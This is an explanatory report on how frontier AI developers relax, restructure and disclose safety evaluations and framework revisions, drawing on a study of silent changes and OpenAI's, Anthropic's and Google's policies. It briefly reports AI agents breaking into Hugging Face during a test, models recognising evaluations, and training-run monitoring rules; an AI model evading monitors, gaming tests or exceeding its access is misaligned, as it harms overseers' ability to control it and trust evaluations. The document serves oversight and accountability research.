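# Disclosing Relaxed or Restructured AI Safety Evaluations: What Must Be Reported, When and to Whom

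## What does a safety evaluation decide, and how can it be relaxed?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, run safety evaluations before release to test whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer systems. Safety evaluations also test how a model behaves, such as whether it misleads users or exceeds its permissions, and how well safeguards like filters, monitoring and access rules prevent people from misusing dangerous abilities. Companies use the results to help decide whether to release the model, release it with protections, or hold it back.

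Developers publish two kinds of document about that decision. In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which evaluations it will run, which results matter and what it will do about them. In a system card (some developers call it a model card), it reports what the evaluations of one model found and which safeguards it applied. Readers have to compare the two to check whether a developer did what it said it would. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Laws in California and the European Union now impose duties on developers concerning these documents, and OpenAI publishes a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet those duties.

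### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to follow step by step, though OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI starts with a threat model, an account of how a model could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It uses the threat model to set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. One way to reach the "Critical" threshold is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous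 new threat.

Nobody can measure that directly, because no company will ask novices to build weapons, so OpenAI uses proxies. Its "scalable evaluations" are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance to signal that the model may have reached the dangerous level. Its "deep dives" are slower and more expensive: experts probe the model by hand, outside organisations evaluate it, or researchers run laboratory studies, partly to validate the automated scores. In both cases, testers try to draw out the model's full capability, which is called elicitation. OpenAI says it uses the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps). Even then, it treats the result as a lower bound, because users may find better techniques later.

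The scores go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed one, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with the protections against it and estimates the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

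Other developers' chains differ in the details. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and Google looks more closely at any model that crosses one. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the common pattern as two thresholds in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm and, if it does, whether the safeguards make it acceptable to deploy the model or train it further.

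In that sequence, a low score can be more decisive than a high one, because it can end the inquiry, whereas a high score brings in experts, safeguards and an argument about the remaining risk. Google considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it reaches none of the company's capability levels, and OpenAI's advisory group may recommend no further action when the automated scores stay below their thresholds. A test that underestimates a model's capabilities can therefore prevent every protection that would have followed, even if no one decided to weaken a safeguard.

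High scores on safety evaluations sometimes restrict what a company releases. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that after further evaluations it believed its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which obliged it to apply stronger safeguards. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model with the same rating, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. All of this comes from OpenAI's own statements, but it is still decent evidence that evaluations can change what a company releases, so it matters when a company changes the evaluations.

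### Five places where a change can enter

A relaxation is any change that makes an evaluation easier to pass, narrower, later, less independent or less binding. It can occur in the written rule, the design of the test, how the rule is applied to one release, a retest after a bad result, or the deployed system.

**The written rule.** When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk" but would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. OpenAI described the revision as streamlining its levels into two clear thresholds. Both descriptions fit the text, and whether the standard was lowered depends on how much OpenAI requires before it calls a risk "sufficiently minimized". The revision also removed persuasion from the framework, which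 clearly narrowed its scope. Smaller wording changes can loosen a rule too, such as replacing "must" with "may" or no longer naming a tester. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracks six dimensions of a commitment that can change in this way: its scope, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses and what follows from a result. It finds that developers often revise their frameworks without fully accounting for the changes.

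A rule that allows a company to relax its safeguards can also require it to disclose the change. Under OpenAI's framework, if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

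**The design of the test** can make it easier to pass. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer gets the reassuring result when the model does badly, so the test becomes easier to pass with harder tasks, a higher threshold for concern, or less effort to elicit the capability. A test of safeguards works the other way, since weaker attacks make the safeguards look better. Effort alone can change a score substantially. Suppose a model solves a hacking task one time in ten. The same model has a 10% chance of success with a single attempt, but about 65% with ten independent attempts if any success counts.

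METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, illustrates how many settings an evaluation can have. Testers run a model on long tasks until its performance levels off or the computing bill matches what a skilled human would charge for the work. They get enough computing power for repeat runs and enough time to find bugs that would lower the score. A developer could cut any of these without changing the test's name or pass mark. The pass mark can also change. Google allows itself to update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

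A developer can leave the rule and the test unchanged but decide that they do not apply to a particular release, or do not apply yet. Sometimes the developer waives a requirement for that release, but often its framework already contains an exemption. Google may skip its capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. It requires a new assessment for a later version of a model only when that version is meaningfully more capable and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risk. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for models that it distils or fine-tunes from one below the High threshold, unless it has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. METR's template allows lighter testing of models "similarly safe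 or safer" than one already assessed. It also allows a developer to delay the full model report by up to 15 business days if it issues an interim one.

These provisions are mostly sensible, because a company that ships small updates every few weeks cannot run a laboratory study for each one. But each provision depends on the developer's judgement of its own model, and a generous judgement has the same effect as weakening the rule, even though the published rule doesn't change.

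**A retest after an unfavourable result.** Rerunning the same test on the same model because staff disliked the first result relaxes the evaluation, even if each run follows the protocol exactly. Repeating an evaluation is often justified for other reasons, such as a broken scoring script. METR's template requires a new round of risk assessment after a developer has acted on an unacceptable risk, to check whether the fix worked.

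**The deployed system.** People use a model together with its instructions, filters, tools and access rules, and a developer can change any of these after release. Letting customers fine-tune the model, or connecting it to new tools, changes what they can do with it, while the existing test results stay the same. OpenAI's framework counts such a change as a new deployment when it makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable", but someone at OpenAI has to notice that this has happened.

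### Why a changed test is not always a weaker one

Restructuring is any change in how a developer builds or organises an evaluation. It may make the evaluation stricter, looser, or stricter in some ways and looser in others. A developer that never restructured its tests would end up with useless ones, because a test can't distinguish safer models from more dangerous ones once every new model gets the same result. If every model passes a test of good behaviour, they may all behave well or may all have learned to recognise the test.

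OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that test environments that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the company has to keep making them more realistic. Artificial tests can make models look either safer or less safe than they are in real use. In one study, OpenAI's researchers were surprised to find that models that tended to reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained somewhat useful for ranking models even where its absolute scores were inaccurate.

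A replacement evaluation can be stricter than the one it replaces. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 research paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may miss how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a dangerous request at first, then comply later in the conversation after the user has reframed it a few times. A developer that replaces single-prompt tests with long conversations has dropped its old test but made the evaluation harder to pass.

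OpenAI's April 2025 revision is a more mixed case. The company put more weight on automated evaluations, citing more frequent model releases, and kept deep dives as a periodic check. Automation lets it test every covered release with the same suite. It also means that the advisory group gets expert evidence when it asks for it, and the group has less reason to ask when the automated scores are reassuring. Which effect is larger depends on how often the group asks in practice, which can't be determined from the framework's wording. It is easier to establish whether a change to a single test relaxes it, because the developer can run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both results.

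### A hypothetical developer

Larkfield, an imaginary company, promises in its safety framework to run two biology evaluations on every new model. The first is an automated test of 200 questions about laboratory work, which the model passes by answering fewer than 60% correctly. The second is a trial in which biologists work with the model for two weeks and judge how far a novice could get with its help.

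Larkfield is late with its next release and drops the expert trial. It runs the automated test on a version of the model from before the last six weeks of training. The model answers 126 questions correctly, or 63%, and fails. Staff run the test again, and the model answers 116 correctly, or 58%. Larkfield then releases the finished model with a system card that includes the line "Biology evaluations passed."

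A reader of that line would not know that Larkfield had promised a trial with experts and not held it, or who made that decision and why. The reader also would not know that the tested and released models differ by six weeks of training, or that there was a first run, what it scored, and what happened before the second: whether someone fixed a scoring fault, retrained the model, reduced the elicitation effort, or just reran the test. Comparing versions of Larkfield's framework would not help, because Larkfield has not changed the text.

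All of this may have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the biologists had already tried a nearly identical model, the last six weeks of training changed only the model's tone, and the scoring script had counted some blank answers as correct. Or perhaps Larkfield expected the trial to go badly, spent those six weeks training the model on scientific papers, and reran the test because it had nothing to lose by trying again. The line in the system card would be the same in either case, and only people inside Larkfield can tell which happened.

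## How much of a framework revision does the developer's own account reveal?

Larkfield never changed its written rules, so its readers had no new text to compare with the old. When a developer does rewrite its safety framework, readers can compare the two versions, but few will, because the documents are long and developers move and reword passages. Most readers depend on what the developer publishes with the new text, such as a blog post or a list of changes. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, found that across eight revisions, developers left 30% of the important changes out of these accounts and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed.

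### What counts as a change, and as disclosing it

Zhu collected 43 framework files from the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit, along with nine companion documents. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs for the main results. Developers had published accounts of the revisions for eight of the twelve; the other four were from xAI, which published none. Anthropic had issued redlines (marked-up copies that show every edit) for five more pairs, and Zhu treated those as fully disclosed after tracing one as a check. Zhu did not trace the remaining two pairs.

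Developers replaced nine framework files without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But in March 2025 Meta replaced its version 1.1 with a text, also labelled 1.1, that no longer covered models that only match the most capable ones. The new text also changed the conditions under which Meta promised not to release a model.

The unit of analysis is the commitment, a statement that commits a developer to a practice at any strength from "must" to "may". A plain description of current practice counts at full strength. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer one that governs the same thing and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for additions. The resulting sheet has 710 rows.

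A change is material if it alters at least one of the six dimensions described earlier, such as a commitment's scope or how strongly it binds. Changing "will" to "aim to" is material, and so is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Such a list commits the developer to every item in it, whereas items after "for example" only illustrate a rule. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if it becomes stricter in one respect and looser in another.

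Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta's account of its 2026 revision sometimes makes both clear. The old framework ruled out releasing a model that reached the "high" risk threshold, and Meta wrote in its changelog that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations." Zhu codes that change as announced. Microsoft used to promise a discussion about improving its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. It described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which doesn't tell a reader whether the discussions became more or less frequent. Zhu codes that change as partially announced. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The 2025 version has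 only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentions the change, so Zhu codes it as silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the developer's account does not identify, and Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

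The eight revisions for which the developer gave an account contain 392 material changes. Developers announced 140 of these, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate of unannounced changes, which includes the partially announced ones, is (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which excludes them, is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
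|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List of changes | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List of changes | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List of changes | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
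| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List of changes | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | List of changes | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

The strict rate suits readers who rely on the developer's account alone, because they need to know the direction of each change to tell whether the developer has loosened its rules. The lenient rate is fairer for readers willing to check both versions of the framework, since they need only a hint about where to look.

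Every material change counts equally in both rates, so Microsoft's move to less frequent discussions counts as much as Meta's decision to allow releases it had ruled out. The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced anything in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

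### How firm the percentages are

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and Zhu checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. As a test, Claude models then coded everything again three times, and their codes differed from Zhu's often enough that Zhu re-examined 249 rows. The strict rate barely moved, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate was not very stable, falling from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu decided that many changes first coded as silent had been vaguely mentioned.

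Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty changes. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on which changes were material, but less on whether the developer had announced a change. Krippendorff's alpha for the second question was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Krippendorff sets 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether an announcement was partial or full. The strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55% under the models' codes and 58% under Zhu's.

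It seems safe to conclude that readers of these accounts can't identify about half of the material changes, and perhaps as many as two-thirds. The difference between 55% and 64% shouldn't be given much weight. It would help to have a human coder with no stake in the hypothesis check the work, particularly since all the models that checked it came from Anthropic, whose policy supplies 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the materials needed to do this. There is no comparable figure for any other industry, so nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually bad at disclosing changes.

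### Are developers quieter about loosening their rules?

Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, developers materially changed 306 existing commitments, and they weakened, removed or relocated 230 of those, or 75%. The share is still 70% when Zhu leaves out the changes that went both ways. It doesn't show whether the frameworks as a whole got weaker, because it excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. Counting those additions as changes too lowers the share from 75% to 48%.

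Developers also seem to have been less open about the changes that loosened their rules. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, although the gap in Anthropic's version 3.0 is only two percentage points, and OpenAI's revision contains only two strengthenings for comparison.

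Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, argued that specialisation prevents anyone in a large organisation from seeing all of its deviations together. This could explain why a changelog omits some changes, but not why it omits weakenings more often than other changes. Other sociologists describe organisations that keep up a formal structure for outsiders while doing something different in practice. Such an organisation would talk more about what it adds than what it loosens. Zhu thinks the data fit the second explanation better, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to conceal the changes. The people who write changelogs may just be the most enthusiastic about the new procedures.

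The evidence for the gap is weaker than the 70% and 52% suggest. On the lenient reading, which counts only complete omissions, the gap almost disappears, since developers left out 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They were vaguer about the weakenings, but the coders disagreed most about what counted as vague or clear. Zhu's significance test for the gap (p = 0.022) also treats each change as independent, although all the changes in one revision share a single account. Zhu gives that as a reason to distrust the same test when comparing different kinds of account. The asymmetry is plausible, but establishing it would take more revisions and human coders.

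Whether an account is narrative or itemised makes no clear difference to how much it reveals. Narrative accounts have a strict rate of 70% and itemised ones 61%, but with only eight revisions that difference could be due to chance. Length is a weak predictor too. Zhu finds that the number of separate items a developer lists predicts the rate better, and compares Microsoft's six items, with a strict rate of 86%, to OpenAI's twelve, with 57%. But Microsoft had 21 changes to report and OpenAI had 42, so both companies published one item for every three and a half changes. When Zhu divides the number of items by the number of changes, the correlation with the strict rate weakens from -0.58 to -0.13. The content of the items probably matters more than their number.

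Redlines reveal more than version histories and changelogs, almost by definition. Zhu checked Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes, all visible in the redline. Someone who read only the version history and the changelog would have missed one change completely and learned of another but not its direction.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes in it, more than in any other revision. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. It published more than 14,000 words about the revision, but that account left 58 of the changes undisclosed on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. It did not publish a redline, though it has for all four revisions since.

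Anthropic did announce the most important change. Under version 2.2, if a model in training became capable enough to need the company's ASL-3 security standard (the third of its AI Safety Levels), Anthropic would pause training until the standard was in place. Version 3.0 contains no such unconditional promise. Anthropic now commits to delay development as needed only if it has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. The company explained that it wanted "difficult but still achievable" promises that it could realistically keep on its own, and that it would continue to map the risks it thinks the whole industry has to address together.

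Anthropic was less open about having softened its original pledge before it announced in 2026 that it was giving up unilateral pauses. In its first policy, from 2023, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to follow its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this, for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards it couldn't yet implement, with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The interim measures still had to provide the same level of assurance as those safeguards. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account.

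Several other changes in version 3.0 are harder to find. Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no threshold yet, and it doesn't mention this in its account of the revision. Version 2.2 set out plans for security audits, including independent validation and tests by renowned outside experts. A separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, now has a shorter, more general passage on independent review, but Anthropic doesn't connect the two in its account. Version 2.2 also called for a full assessment once a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that takes account of better algorithms). Anthropic replaced that trigger with risk reports every three to six months, and announced the new schedule without saying that it had dropped the trigger.

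Zhu can also be generous in coding a change as "announced". Anthropic removed a sentence that committed it, in the security context, to delete model weights (the files that contain a trained model). Its announcement never mentions deleting weights, but Zhu eventually coded the change as announced because Anthropic had explained that it was loosening its unilateral commitments as a class. Readers would have to know about the old commitment to realise that this explanation covered it.

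Anthropic had faced a similar complaint in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's version-history page didn't explicitly flag the removal of that promise, although a redline linked from the page discussed it. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete pointed out that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", which the current policy lacked. Anthropic also disputed that it could change the policy at any time, since its board has to approve revisions.

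The Frontier Compliance Framework's changelog covers four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In March 2026 Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". In June it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It also revised its threshold for automated AI research that month, to "better reflect the underlying threat model", and changed it again in July to match its Responsible Scaling Policy. None of these entries shows whether a threshold went up or down. Comparing the versions would normally settle that, but the portal that hosts them no longer offered the first three when Zhu collected the documents.

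### Two thresholds that lost their numbers

Until September 2025, one capability level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development so much that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, the company removed the 2x example and the dates, so the text now reads "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

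Under the old wording, an outsider could have argued about whether progress had doubled since 2020–2024. "Historical rates" might include the most recent and fastest years, so the bar would rise as AI development speeds up. Under Zhu's own rules, an example introduced by "e.g." is illustrative, so removing "2x" might not be material by itself. Removing the fixed baseline surely is.

DeepMind also deleted the words "can or", which Zhu quotes but does not discuss. This may be the larger loosening. Previously, a model reached the level if it could produce the acceleration. Now it must have already done so, but an evaluation before release can only test what a model is able to do. The company's early-warning evaluations may still catch such a model before it reaches the level.

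DeepMind said it wanted to concentrate on the most severe risks. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. They did not mention the doubling, the dates or the move from "can" to "has", and "sharpened" is an odd way to describe replacing a number with an adjective. They were more specific about what the company had tightened, such as adding a capability level for harmful manipulation and extending safety reviews to large internal deployments of advanced research models.

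On the strict reading, all 17 of the weakenings Zhu found in that revision are silent, compared with four of the seven strengthenings. DeepMind's next revision, in April 2026, has the best strict rate of the eight at 48%, but all six of its weakenings are silent, compared with two of its ten strengthenings. Its rate is higher mainly because it had more strengthenings to report.

In December 2025, xAI's framework allowed the company to deploy a system if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This limit was very lenient, but anyone who ran the test could check whether a model met it. In June 2026, xAI replaced this limit with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk, "incorporating a margin of security". The new criteria may be stricter in practice, but nobody outside the company can tell, because there is no longer a number to compare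 with a test result.

xAI gave no reason for this change, or for any other. It made 88 material changes over four revisions and published no account of any of them, including one that weakened a promise of external testing for its safeguards. Because Zhu's rate measures the quality of an account, the four revisions have no rate at all, and xAI is missing from the headline figures. If one counts its 88 changes as silent, the strict rate rises from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate from 30% to 43%.

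### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework, and it gave its reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During a test in July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company also had early evidence that its Astra model might be capable of critical cyberattacks. It wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and covers training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for similar systems built elsewhere.

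OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by the end of November 2026, so there is no account of the rewrite to judge. When it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September, OpenAI linked to the framework of April 2025. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November it described how it now evaluates models and safeguards at each stage, with a safety review before a model can move to the next one, but it did so in another blog post rather than in a new framework.

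Before the breach, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which a model used tools. By August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and all evaluations that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier Sol model. When the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

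These practices look like a considerable tightening, but it is hard to know how firmly they bind the company, because OpenAI described the 30-minute rule as part of its "current implementation". If the rewritten framework promises only to monitor training and respond promptly, that would be a new commitment relative to the 2025 text but a retreat from what OpenAI said it was doing in August 2026. Zhu's method compares one framework with the next, so it would not reveal the retreat. To see it, readers would also need to compare the new version with the company's posts from August to November.

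In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document applies the relevant parts of it. The company can revise either one, so anyone tracking changes will have to check both, since a change missing from one changelog may appear in the other.

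### Would a list of every change help?

California and the EU already require developers to explain their revisions, but a developer can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes also requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67% in the five since. Eight revisions are far too few to judge the law, but there is no sign so far that requiring developers to justify their revisions has made their accounts more complete.

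Listing the changes should take a company little effort, since it needs to know what it has altered anyway and can produce a redline in minutes. But a redline shows readers the edits without showing which of them matter or whether they loosen the rule, so Zhu is too quick to argue that it would satisfy the duty automatically. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic never stated the direction of two of the five changes. Redlines also work best for small revisions. A redline of version 3.0, which was thoroughly rewritten, would probably consist of long deleted passages followed by long new ones, and readers would still have to work out which old promise had become which new one.

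A table would be more useful, listing each old commitment beside the new one and stating whether the developer considers the new one stricter or looser. The developer would still decide which changes to include and could describe a weakening as neutral. But it would have to put that judgement in writing next to both texts, where a reader could dispute it without first having to find the change. Regulators could also check the table. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must send each new version of their framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, so the office will have the old and new texts even if a developer takes the old one down.

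## What is disclosed when a test is skipped, shortened or replaced?

Readers can spot a change made for a single release, rather than to the framework itself, only by comparing an account of that release with the framework's rules. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish such an account for "major deployments", covering the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each risk category, its reasons for deploying the model and any other decisive context. For models beyond the High threshold, it will also describe the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety.

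These promises cover the tests that OpenAI ran. Readers can notice a skipped test only if they know that OpenAI should have run it. That is hard to know because the framework requires a "suite" of automated evaluations for every covered model but doesn't name the tests in it. If a biology test appears in one system card but not in the next, OpenAI may have dropped it, replaced it with a better one or decided that the new model didn't need it.

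OpenAI keeps a fuller record internally, including the reports that go to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions, and employees can ask for a summary. The Decoder wrote in 2025 that OpenAI planned to publish its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports with each new model, but in the framework OpenAI promises only information about the results and safeguards. If an employee reports a breach of the framework, OpenAI promises to investigate and to take corrective action if the report is substantiated, but it doesn't promise to tell anyone outside the company. The public therefore depends largely on journalists and former employees, or on someone noticing that a report never appeared.

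### Releases without a report

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, the same week as its revised safety framework, and published no safety report for it. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. On that view, the rule on safety reports did not apply to GPT-4.1, so OpenAI had not waived it.

The framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It gives o1 and o3 as examples but doesn't define "frontier". More broadly, it covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, and OpenAI doesn't specifically promise to publish those decisions.

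OpenAI may well have been right about GPT-4.1. If a company has already tested a stronger model and found it below the High threshold, it learns little from running the same tests on a weaker one. To check whether this applied to GPT-4.1, readers would need to know which stronger model OpenAI had in mind and how it knew that GPT-4.1 was weaker. OpenAI could explain both in a paragraph. Readers would also need to know whether OpenAI skipped the tests or ran them without publishing the results, since either would explain a missing report.

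Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful new models. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had less room to do this, at least on paper. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers models that meet the definitions in California and EU law, which rely partly on the computing power used in training. OpenAI promises to document its risk assessment for each of these models and publish details at launch. It still decides for itself which other models count as frontier.

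Goldman and Kahn wrote that other companies, which they did not name, had published their safety reports months after a release or not at all. A late report is of no use to people who had to decide at launch whether to rely on the model. It also leaves unclear whether the developer finished the tests before the release and was slow to write them up, or ran them afterwards, in which case they played no part in the decision to release. The report needs to give the dates of the tests to show which happened.

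Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because its revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for some purpose. He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated. The exemption is narrower than his summary suggests. It covers only models derived from a model below the High threshold, and it does not apply if there is reason to suspect a jump in capability.

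OpenAI says it will assess updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but it is hard to notice such an increase in a model that nobody has tested. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework partly fills this gap with "lighter-touch" evaluations, which the company uses to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. But it says only that it "may" run them when it updates a model or suspects that the model's risks have changed, and it makes no separate promise to publish the results.

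### Less time to test

The Decoder noted that the April 2025 revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company's shift towards automated evaluations may partly explain the shorter reviews. If software can do in a day what took staff three weeks by hand, a much shorter review may be just as thorough.

Some of the work doesn't speed up in this way, because experts need time to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model. So the number of days is weak evidence about the quality of a review. Better evidence would be how many hours the experts spent with the model, how many attempts it had at each task and whether the testers had the final version. OpenAI's framework sets no minimum standard for any of these, so the company can relax all three without waiving a rule. Whether readers would learn of this depends on how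 much detail OpenAI gives about the "scope" of its testing.

A short schedule can also rule out independent testing. OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible" if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. If an outside laboratory needed four weeks for a study and OpenAI planned to release the model in ten days, the study would not be feasible. OpenAI could skip it without breaking its promise, even though it chose the release date. When a system card mentions no outside evaluation, there may have been no qualified evaluator, OpenAI may have seen no need for one, or it may not have left enough time. A developer could clarify the reason by stating when it first gave outsiders access and how much time they had requested.

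### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

OpenAI can also lower its safeguards in response to a rival's release, but it must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has released a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. It may then adjust only the safeguards in that area of capability, so a rival's weak biological safeguards would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. The adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk. OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the rival and share information to show this.

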